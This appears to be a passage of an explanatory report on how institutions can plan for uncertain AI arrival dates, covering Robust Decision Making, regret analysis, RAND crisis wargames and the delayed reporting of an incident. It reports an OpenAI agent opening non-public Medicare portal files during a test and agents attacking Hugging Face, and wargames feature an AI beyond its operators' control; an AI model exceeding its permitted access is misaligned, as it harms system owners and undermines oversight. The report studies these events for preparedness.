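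The institution can also choose a fast scenario that it knows it can pass. A director whose repaired plan will be ready in November 2027 may choose to test it against January 2028. The AI Futures Project's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. If that were the agency's milestone, the repaired plan would fail for arrivals in the first nine months of that range. The agency should therefore report the earliest arrival it is ready for, not just that it passed. Outsiders can then compare November 2027 with whichever forecast they believe.

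Plan A has a similar weakness on purpose. Alexander explains that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would. This lets the authors show what a good outcome could look like, but the scenario can't be used to test whether an American government would make those decisions in time. Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell the goals from the forecasts. The authors try to separate the two in a supplement, and anyone testing the plan should start there.

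Even a well-designed test fails if the people in charge dismiss the result. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo described one of the war games that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In his account, the officer playing the Americans put his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, even though the game had just tested that assumption. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way. The agency could make the result harder to dismiss by having someone outside the planning team choose the fast scenario, and by requiring a written reason from any director who wants to set the result aside.

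## How can a plan be tested against many possible dates at once?

The agency that supervises AI companies has tested its plan against January 2028 and January 2030. But the milestone could arrive in 2029 or 2034, the work could take twice as long as planned, and companies could refuse to cooperate. A plan that works under each of these conditions alone may fail when two of them occur together. Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, lets planners test hundreds or thousands of such combinations on a computer.

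The method is meant for *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model of how actions lead to results. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. AI timelines involve all three disagreements. Kokotajlo and Lifland give different probabilities, Naam and METR rely on different measurements, and people disagree about how much delay to AI's benefits added safety is worth.

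### Running the analysis backwards

Planners usually settle on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and say it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people can get stuck arguing about the forecast instead of the plan, or become overconfident and pick a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. In Robust Decision Making, planners start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

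1. The people involved agree on their goals, the strategies they could follow, what they are uncertain about, and a model that connects these.
2. Analysts run each strategy through many futures. Each future is one combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They revise the strategies to remove the worst failures, run them again, and compare what each revision gains with what it costs.

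They repeat this until the participants settle on a *robust* strategy, one that performs acceptably across the plausible futures, though perhaps best in none.

Using a model in this way is called *exploratory modelling*. Analysts use the model to work out what would follow if a given set of assumptions were true, without claiming that it predicts what will happen. The idea grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war in the two months before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight. Lempert later thought the sceptics should have asked instead whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to send.

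### A water plan in California

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies wholesale water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, made a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. Its planners did not consider climate change. Two years later RAND helped the agency test the plan.

Lempert and colleagues describe how the researchers built a computer model of the region's water supply and ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030. The futures differed in climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology, and how far the utility met its own targets for groundwater and recycling. The utility counted the plan as a failure in any future where carrying it out and covering any shortages cost at least 20% more than its best estimate.

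The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Statistical analysis of six uncertain factors traced the failures to three conditions that had to occur together: rain and snow declined by at least 10%, the amount of that water seeping into the region's aquifers declined by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these is missing, the plan should do reasonably well. The managers could therefore prepare for this specific combination, which is easier than preparing for climate change in general.

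The researchers then tried other versions of the plan. In one, the utility took the same early steps but compared projected supply and demand every five years, and acted if the gap was too large. This cut the failures to about 30. The utility chose that version and added more recycling and storage of water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. Nobody had good cost figures for the alternatives, so the researchers ranked them by how hard they would be to carry out.

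The plan's failure in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had established how likely each future was. The new plan did better in the model, but Lempert and colleagues don't report whether the region later had fewer shortages. They do report that even people who doubted climate change supported the new plan. A utility can wait five years between checks because water supplies usually change slowly, but if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles fifteen times in five years.

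### The agency's plan in 42 futures

The agency's staff could run a small version of this analysis in a spreadsheet. Suppose the milestone can arrive in any January from 2028 to 2034. The agency's work can finish on schedule, take a third longer or take twice as long, and companies can grant voluntary access to their models or refuse it. That makes 42 futures (7 × 3 × 2).

The slack rule is the model, and a plan fails if anything essential is unfinished when the milestone arrives. The original plan relies on the inspection law, the laboratory and the agency's own secure computing. The repaired plan adds voluntary access, contracted testers and rented computing, which the staff assume will stay available until the permanent versions are ready. If companies refuse access, the repaired plan has to wait for the inspection law.

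| How long the work takes | Original plan fails in | Repaired plan fails in, if companies grant access | Repaired plan fails in, if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2028, 2029 | No year | 2028 |
| A third longer | 2028–2030 | 2028 | 2028, 2029 |
| Twice as long | 2028–2031 | 2028 | 2028–2030 |

The original plan doesn't depend on companies granting access, so it fails in the same nine of 21 futures whether they grant it or refuse. That makes 18 failures out of 42, compared with eight for the repaired plan. From 2029 onwards, the repaired plan fails only if both companies refuse access and the work overruns. Staff who changed one assumption at a time would have missed this, because neither problem alone makes the plan fail from that year on.

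The staff can now look for a revision that addresses that combination. Suppose parliament could pass a short law within twelve months that lets inspectors into the companies until the full law takes effect. This would cut the failures from eight to four, with the remaining four all in January 2028 with an overrun. But the agency would have to use up parliamentary time and political goodwill on a law it may not need, since companies might have cooperated anyway. Ministers would have to judge whether preventing four failures justifies that.

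Leaders often don't see information of this kind. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes what the economist Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. Junior staff know how uncertain their information is, but their doubts get left out as summaries are passed up to leaders. A director who hears only that the repaired plan "will be ready in November 2027" doesn't learn that this date depends on the goodwill of the companies the agency supervises.

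### What each strategy would cost

If we only count failures, a plan that is a month late looks the same as one that is two years late, and the cost of being ready is left out. Suppose a central bank is protecting the country's payment system against attackers who use AI. Some of the work is slow, such as replacing the software that settles payments between banks, while staff training and emergency drills are quick. The bank could keep its present plan, speed everything up, or start only the slow tasks early.

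The costs below are invented. They are in millions of euros and include both the bank's spending and any damage from attacks.

| Strategy | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2034 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 100 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Speed everything up | 40 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Start only the slow tasks early | 55 | 18 | 20 | 15 |

*Regret* is how much worse the chosen strategy turns out than the best strategy for the scenario that occurred. If AI arrives in 2028, speeding everything up is cheapest, at a cost of 40, and a bank that kept its plan has a regret of 60. If AI arrives in 2034, keeping the plan is cheapest, and a bank that sped everything up has a regret of 35. Starting only the slow tasks early is never the cheapest strategy, but its regret is never more than 15.

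The bank can use these costs without agreeing on a forecast. Let *p* be the probability that AI arrives in 2028, and suppose the alternative is 2030. Compared with keeping the plan, starting the slow tasks early saves 45 if AI arrives in 2028 and costs an extra 8 if it arrives in 2030. It has the lower expected cost when

45*p* > 8(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 15%. If the alternative is 2034, the extra cost is 10 and the threshold is about 18%. For any mixture of 2030 and 2034, the threshold lies between these two figures.

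If *p* is high enough, the bank should speed everything up instead. Starting only the slow tasks early costs 15 more than speeding everything up if AI arrives in 2028, but 17 less if it arrives in 2030 and 25 less if it arrives in 2034. Starting only the slow tasks early therefore has the lower expected cost until *p* reaches about 53% if the alternative is 2030, or about 63% if it is 2034. Two officials who put the chance of 2028 at 20% and 50% should choose the same strategy, even if they also disagree about what happens after 2028.

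Real forecasters disagree by about that much. Kokotajlo's March estimate for TED-AI was 27%, and the AI Futures Project's November estimate was 35–65%. At 27%, or in the lower half of the November range, the bank would start only the slow tasks early. At 65% it should speed everything up. Someone who expected AGI around 2050 would keep the plan.

### Four ways to choose

With agreed probabilities, the bank could choose the strategy with the lowest expected cost, just as it can use the cost formula to choose a readiness date. Without them, it needs another rule. It could choose the strategy with the least bad worst case, or the one whose largest regret is smallest. It could also set an acceptable cost and choose the strategy that stays within it in the most futures. RAND's analysts often use a version of this last rule, as they did when they counted failures in the water study.

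| Strategy | Expected cost, if the three dates are equally likely | Worst case | Largest regret | Dates on which the cost is 15 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 40 | 100 | 60 | 2 of 3 |
| Speed everything up | 40 | 45 | 35 | None |
| Start only the slow tasks early | 31 | 55 | 15 | None |

Expected cost and regret both favour starting the slow tasks early. The worst-case rule favours speeding everything up, and a bank that wants to spend no more than 15 in as many futures as possible should keep its plan.

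The worst-case rule gives a different answer from regret because it depends only on each strategy's most expensive outcome. Speeding everything up has a worst case of 45, against 55 for starting the slow tasks early, so the rule favors it even though it costs about twice as much if AI arrives in 2030 or 2034. The rule makes sense if a loss above 50 would destroy the payment system and the bank could survive anything smaller. A bank that can absorb a loss of 55 would be paying a lot to avoid a slightly worse outcome.

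The result of the "good enough" rule depends on where the bank sets the limit. At 15, keeping the plan is acceptable on two of the three dates, and the other strategies are acceptable on none. At 50, speeding everything up is acceptable on all three dates and wins. At 55, starting the slow tasks early is also acceptable on all three, so the two strategies tie. A limit is useful when it comes from outside the analysis, such as from a law or a fixed budget. If officials choose it after seeing the table, they can make almost any strategy win.

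Regret suits institutions whose critics will judge them in hindsight, including most public bodies. But it measures only the gap between the chosen option and the best available one, so it can be small even when every option is terrible. A bank that loses €500 million when the best strategy would have lost €490 million has a regret of only €10 million.

The rules tend to agree when one strategy protects well against early arrival and costs little extra if AI arrives late. If starting its slow tasks early cost the bank 38 in 2028 instead of 55, that strategy would have the best worst case, the smallest regret and the lowest expected cost. Looking for such an improvement would therefore often be more useful for officials than arguing about which rule is right.

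### How the results can mislead

The result depends on which futures the planners include. With a limit of 15, keeping the bank's plan is acceptable on two of three dates. If the staff add 2036 and 2038, and the plan costs 10 in those years too, it is acceptable on four of five, even though adding those dates does not make AI any less likely to arrive in 2028. Rules based on the worst case or regret are less sensitive to extra futures of the same kind, but adding one disastrous future can change their results.

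The agency's 42 futures also leave out the danger from the "Plateau" scenario, a harmful model that anyone can download. Adding that possibility would make 84 futures, and the repaired plan would fail in all 42 new ones and in eight of the original ones.

Institutions may have reasons to leave out uncomfortable futures. Popper describes how the US Defense Department negotiates official planning scenarios among all the armed services. The process is so laborious and delicate that nobody wants to reopen it once the services have agreed, partly because a new scenario might make one service's programmes look bad. The scenarios are meant to help planners think about uncertainty, but any uncertainty the services left out tends to stay out. An agency that spent six months agreeing on its 42 futures could easily behave the same way.

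The list of strategies can also mislead, even if it includes an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a supplier offers the central bank a security product that works almost perfectly until the end of 2029 and then becomes useless. It would cost 5 if AI arrives in 2028 and 90 if it arrives in 2030 or 2034. The bank has staff for only one strategy.

| Strategy | Largest regret without the new product | Largest regret with it |
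|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 60 | 95 |
| Speed everything up | 35 | 35 |
| Start only the slow tasks early | 15 | 50 |
| Buy the new product | Not available | 80 |

The product has a large regret, so the bank would turn it down. But its availability lowers the best possible cost in 2028 from 40 to 5, which raises the regret of starting only the slow tasks early from 15 to 50. A bank that followed the rule mechanically would now speed everything up because of an offer it had rejected. Expected cost and the worst case don't have this problem, because adding an option doesn't change the figures for the others. Anyone who uses regret should check whether the ranking stays the same when the least attractive options are removed.

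The most serious objection is that nobody has a validated model linking AI progress to results for institutions. The water utility's researchers could rely on records of rainfall, groundwater and demand. There are no comparable records of what happens when an agency is eighteen months late in preparing for an AI that can replace software engineers.

Models of AI progress are weakly tested. Sarma and colleagues point out that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential ones, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results or find errors in their code. Forecasts of AGI have no track record either, because AGI has not arrived. An earlier analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, cited in the RAND review, could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

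Defenders of exploratory modelling reply that it doesn't need accurate predictions. Popper argues that predictive models fail when decision-makers need them most, because the systems are complex and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the unknowns. Adding detail can make the problem worse, since fewer people understand the model and its early simplifications become hidden assumptions.

When analysts can't predict how people will behave, they can test a plan against the full range of possibilities, as RAND did in a study of terrorism insurance. In 2007 the US Congress debated, and then renewed, a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large attacks. The cost to taxpayers depended partly on whether future Congresses would compensate property owners who had no insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no compensation and concluded that the guarantee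 would cost taxpayers money. According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100%, while also varying 16 other uncertain factors. It found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions, and that the official result depended heavily on the assumption of no compensation.

This answers only part of the objection. RAND didn't know what Congress would do, but it could calculate what each choice would cost. With AI, the relationships are uncertain as well as the numbers that go into them. If the agency's staff used a wrong formula for the damage caused by lateness, all 10,000 runs would repeat the mistake. They could run several rival formulas and see whether the plans rank the same under each. They could also do what the 42-future test did and assess only whether the agency is ready, which depends on lead times that people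 can check.

### Has anyone done this for AI timelines?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have simulated competing institutional plans across many AI arrival dates and then searched for the conditions in which they fail. RAND's list of areas where it uses Robust Decision Making includes water, energy and coastal protection, but not AI.

In RAND's own review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues reason similarly. They compare preparing for AGI to military planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which doesn't wait for agreement on the odds. But they reached their recommendations by argument and did not simulate any strategies. Planners have to work through the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios by hand, and these few scenarios can't cover as many combinations as a computer can.

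Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a general case for these methods at a time when he thinks some kind of social transformation is inevitable. He argues that expert advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when the experts are sure to be surprised. He recommends that experts use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. The argument fits AI well, but the paper's abstract does not mention applying it to AI. Two of his other publications from that year, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* and *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, are about climate change.

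*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct proposal for AI. It examines the documents in which AI companies set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. The companies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how they, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha suggests using Robust Decision Making instead of relying on disputed forecasts, and proposes a public "Scenario Response Registry". Independent experts would write a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, when, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

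The agency had to guess in its spreadsheet whether companies would grant access. A commitment filed in such a registry would give it some evidence. Mengesha cites experiments with climate-themed games in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Knowing one another's plans might help with AI for the same reason, although playing a game for small sums is very different from running an AI company.

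Companies also have reason to file vague plans because, as Mengesha acknowledges, ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. The proposal would therefore reward detailed filings, for example with access to publicly funded computing, and make companies post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. It remains a proposal, and it doesn't include a simulation of whether the registry would work.

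Other advocates of these methods want to build open-source simulations that AI policy groups could adapt to their own plans. Each run of the AI Futures Project's existing model could supply one possible arrival date, but analysts would still have to model how long the institution's tasks really take, which people it can hire and what other organisations will do. An agency with records of its past projects knows more about most of this than any forecaster.

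## What do crisis exercises and real incidents show about readiness?

The agency that supervises AI companies plans to have an incident rota by July 2027, so that someone can respond at any hour. Its desk test showed that the rota would exist in time for either date. But the person on call may have no power to make a company switch off a model, or may not hear about the incident until it is over. A *tabletop exercise* can expose such problems. The people who would handle a crisis meet, a facilitator describes events, and they have to say what they would do, on what evidence and on whose authority.

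ISIS Malaysia (2026), a policy institute, proposed a crisis exercise on cyberattacks because every Malaysian ministry now uses or governs digital systems. The exercise would test whether officials know their responsibilities in a crisis, or whether bureaucracy and uncertainty would delay the response. A written plan that names a lead ministry can still fail if the other ministries have never agreed to follow it.

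### RAND's games about advanced AI

RAND runs a series of games called Infinite Potential, in which advanced AI causes a crisis that governments are not ready for. Each game presents an emergency that is also a sign that AI is on its way to transforming society (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, 2025). Players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. They spend about two hours working out what the crisis means and what the government should do.

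A RAND synthesis covers 26 games run from June 2025 to February 2026 using five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. Players had to propose immediate and longer-term responses. The synthesis lists the capabilities and playbooks (instructions prepared in advance) that players believed governments would need if public legitimacy, the economy and technical control of AI all began to collapse.

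*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the Cyber Surprise scenario in detail, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* does the same for a separate scenario. The Cyber Surprise sessions are probably among the 26 games in the synthesis, so they don't add independent support to it.

| | Cyber Surprise | Societal Warfare |
|---|---|---|
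| Games | Six, in 2025 | Seven, from June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Players | RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers |
| Situation | China has an AI that repairs software flaws at great speed, and US spies are losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry, banks and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. | China uses propaganda to exploit Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. |
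| Decision | Whether to strike back, and at whom | Whom to blame, and how to respond |

In Cyber Surprise, many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. Yet they didn't know whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI that its operators no longer controlled, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion. They also lacked reliable information about what the Chinese system could do and how far comparable American models had progressed.

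Players in Societal Warfare also struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. After four games, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) likewise reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that attribution was a central need. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since scenario writers decide how clear the clues are. In Cyber Surprise, they left the evidence against Beijing inconclusive, so no player could have established whether it was responsible. Many players were willing to escalate anyway, which is the more informative result.

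Problems of authority and coordination were most visible in Societal Warfare. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. The United States and its allies had no adequate way to agree on who was responsible and respond together. Players also doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would work against a fast-moving campaign. RAND recommended naming a clear lead for crises that cross jurisdictions and clarifying who has the authority to act. In Cyber Surprise, players repeatedly asked for playbooks on protecting critical infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies.

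The electricity regulator's grid operators are in much the same position as those local officials. An operator may be the first to notice a problem in a control room but not know whether it needs permission to disconnect the system. The regulator could discover this uncertainty in an afternoon's exercise, but not from its software schedule.

The gaps found in an exercise take different amounts of time to fix. A minister might name a lead official within a week, and a small team could write a usable playbook in a few months. A permanent body in which several countries share intelligence and attribute attacks together could easily take years to set up. The two-year difference between the fast and slow scenarios matters little for the first two tasks but could determine whether the joint body exists in time.

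### Do exercises make people better prepared?

RAND's games show what players thought was missing. For Societal Warfare, notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard template, and researchers looked for themes that recurred across the seven games. This method makes the reporting more consistent, but it doesn't test whether the players were right, and a playbook they asked for might be useless in a real crisis.

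The choice of players affects the results too. A law student playing the defence secretary may be more or less willing to escalate than someone who has held the job. Other exercises have used players closer to the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games, with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists in total, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members.

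Even experienced officials may know little about the technology. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) discusses known weaknesses of cyber wargames, including players' unequal knowledge, poorly designed scenarios and the difficulty of collecting usable data. If half the players don't understand what the AI in the scenario can do, they may decide slowly because they were poorly briefed, not because the government is badly organised.

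Running more games doesn't necessarily solve this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, run over four years, of Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible AI futures. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, and it is hard to tell how much they reflect the players' behaviour and how much they reflect the rules of the game.

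An exercise can work more like an experiment. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Tantalus, a game for studying whether threats deter cyberattacks. Players choose an action and then receive any threats that other players make against them. The researchers hope to use data from many games to learn things about deterrence that they couldn't learn otherwise. Testing whether practice helps would require a different comparison. An agency with eight response teams could pick four at random to rehearse, then give all eight the same unfamiliar incident and compare their speed and accuracy. If the rehearsed teams did no better, the agency would have good reason to change its exercises. RAND's games have no such control group, so they can't show that players will handle the next crisis better.

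Crisis exercises are also not evidence that a fast timeline is more likely. RAND researchers studying the national security problems that AGI could cause did not try to guess whether it would arrive in a few years, in a few decades or never. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. A player who has just spent two hours in a vivid crisis might come away thinking a fast timeline is more likely, but the scenario's writers chose that timeline.

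### What AI companies rehearse

Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. Only OpenAI went on the record. A spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" but that the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

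The rest of the report, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), relies on unnamed people. They expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many think a major event will happen within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. If they are right, the agency's rota might not be ready for it. But these are the impressions of an unknown number of insiders, who may have their own reasons to predict a crisis.

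According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians turn to afterwards. This prepares the companies for public anger, but not for stopping an attack or warning the people it threatens. OpenAI may rehearse those things as well, but its statement is too general to tell. Axios doesn't report who took part in any exercise, what went wrong or what a company changed as a result.

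News coverage of the report also shows how easily people can blame the wrong attacker. Axios mentioned a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from customers of South Korean banks. Digital Trends wrote in *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* that "rogue AI agents" had reportedly hit the banks.

The most useful thing a government could learn about a company's exercise would be who calls the authorities and how soon. OpenAI had faced that decision in a real incident weeks earlier.

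### A warning that took 83 days

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal company test opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, adds the date the government first contacted the company.

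| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the agent opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness and notify Australia's signals intelligence agency | 15 September | 88 |
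| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | About 19 September | About 92 |
| Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 95 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took 84 days to send its email, counting from 18 June, the US date when the agent opened the files.

For most of that time, nobody appears to have known. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had not noticed it either, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".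 OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and they didn't see it for almost 36 hours. A weekend passed before they began to validate it. Players in a tabletop exercise don't have to wait like this. Cyber Surprise begins with US intelligence discovering the Chinese system, and the players who must respond are already in the room.

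A law requiring companies to report incidents promptly would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had written within a day of recording the incident, the email would have arrived after about 55 days instead of 83. Australia is moving towards such a law, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported in November that companies would have to report rogue behaviour immediately. But the recommendation the government accepted was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, although OpenAI and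 Anthropic have both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

Services Australia's record suggests that a legal duty may not be enough to ensure prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of them, or 71%, at least 50 days after learning about them. Its plans for breaches at other organisations also acknowledged that it had no legal power to make those organisations share information, a gap that only parliament could close.

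One incident can't establish how long warnings usually take, and Australian ministers described this one as minor. OpenAI may also notice the next incident faster now that it is looking. Everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a city, and officials would spend their time working out who did it. The theft of a model, or an AI reaching a dangerous level inside a company, would be more like the Medicare incident, because outsiders might not know about it until someone told them.

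A plan that assumes prompt warning could therefore start months late. Suppose an agency waits for a company to report a dangerous model before renting secure computing, which takes ten months to arrange. If the report comes 83 days late, the computers will be ready nearly thirteen months after the model appeared. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, those tasks will be about 60% longer by the time the agency starts arranging the computing.

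A delay of hours could be long enough for a cyberattack to succeed. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if that figure is only roughly right, an attacker could have finished before Services Australia's staff opened the email.

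The agency could include this delay in its next exercise. The organisers could have an outsider send a plainly worded warning to the agency's public inbox early one Thursday morning, without telling the staff on call, and time how long the warning takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

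## What should start now, and what should wait for a signal?

The agency that supervises AI companies needs the result of its inbox exercise because it can't start everything at once and wants to delay some tasks until it sees a signal. Waiting is safe only if the time between the signal and the milestone is longer than the task's lead time.

The agency should also ask whether it could undo an action and how much it would regret the action if AI arrived late. It might sort five possible actions like this.

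| Action | Lead time | Can the agency undo it? | Regret if AI arrives late | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff to test AI models | 18 months | Yes, they can move to other work | Small, because they can test today's models | Now |
| Draft a short law that lets inspectors into companies | 3 months | Yes, the draft can stay in a drawer | Very small | Now |
| Rent secure computing | 10 months | Yes, when the contract ends | Moderate | Now if the fast date is January 2028, otherwise at a signal |
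| License every advanced model before release | 24 months | Only with another law | Large | Prepare now, decide at a signal |
| Warn the public of an imminent attack | 1 day | No | Large if no attack comes | Only on strong evidence |

Licensing is the hardest case because it is slow and difficult to reverse. But most of the 24 months would go to drafting rules, consulting companies and hiring examiners, none of which commits anyone to licensing. If that work takes 18 months, the agency can do it now and leave the parliamentary vote until a signal arrives, with only six months of work left.

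### "No regret" actions and the others

Jack Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?*, described his own version of this problem in March 2025. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and writes a newsletter on AI research. He thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, yet he had only ever advocated policies that would also help if it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He called these "no regret" actions:

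- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- helping governments monitor how AI is changing the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies.

Clark thought these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027. Those who expected it that soon might want to go further, and he gave three examples of steps they would probably regret if it came later. A government could push security at AI companies so far that working there became extremely unpleasant, which would slow research and might lead the companies to abandon the measures. It could make independent testing compulsory before a model's release, at the risk of a backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. People worried about AI could dramatise particular misuses to get politicians'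 attention, but politicians might ignore the next warning if those misuses never happened, and the demonstrations might give someone ideas.

Part of Clark's "no regret" list is open to dispute. More chips and electricity would help AI companies build powerful systems sooner, so anyone who thinks the world needs more time might regret that investment in every scenario. Clark's employer would also benefit from it. Independent evaluation is a better example. Compulsory testing is one of Clark's regrettable actions, and a government can't sensibly require tests that nobody can carry out. If it pays for evaluators now, it can make testing compulsory later with much less disruption.

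Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line in their RAND review. The expertise, testing capacity and international forums they recommend for every scenario would stay useful even if researchers switched to a completely different way of building AI. Other strategies are *timeline-contingent*, meaning they make sense only if AI comes early or only if it comes late. For example, strict safety requirements in the near future assume it comes early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it comes late. The jobs example is a useful addition to Clark's, which are all of acting too soon, because officials rarely think of waiting as a bet on the slow scenario.

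The RAND review also matches three kinds of policy to different evidence.

| Policy | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstration that AI has a dangerous ability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it |
| Innovation | Nothing, since support should be continuous | Research programmes, training and computing centres take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
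| Jobs and training | Measurable layoffs, wage changes and productivity gains | Governments can adjust their response as the effects appear, if they have already built the means to respond |

For security, this evidence may arrive too late. If the ability is itself the danger, the demonstration gives no advance notice, and a government that needs a year to respond would be unprotected for that year. It would have to respond faster or find an earlier signal.

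### Safety measures that are ready at any time

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose an "anytime" approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which developers could quickly put safety measures in place whenever they became necessary. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit how companies already build AI. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use for signs of an attack, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted customers, and limit how many people can copy it.

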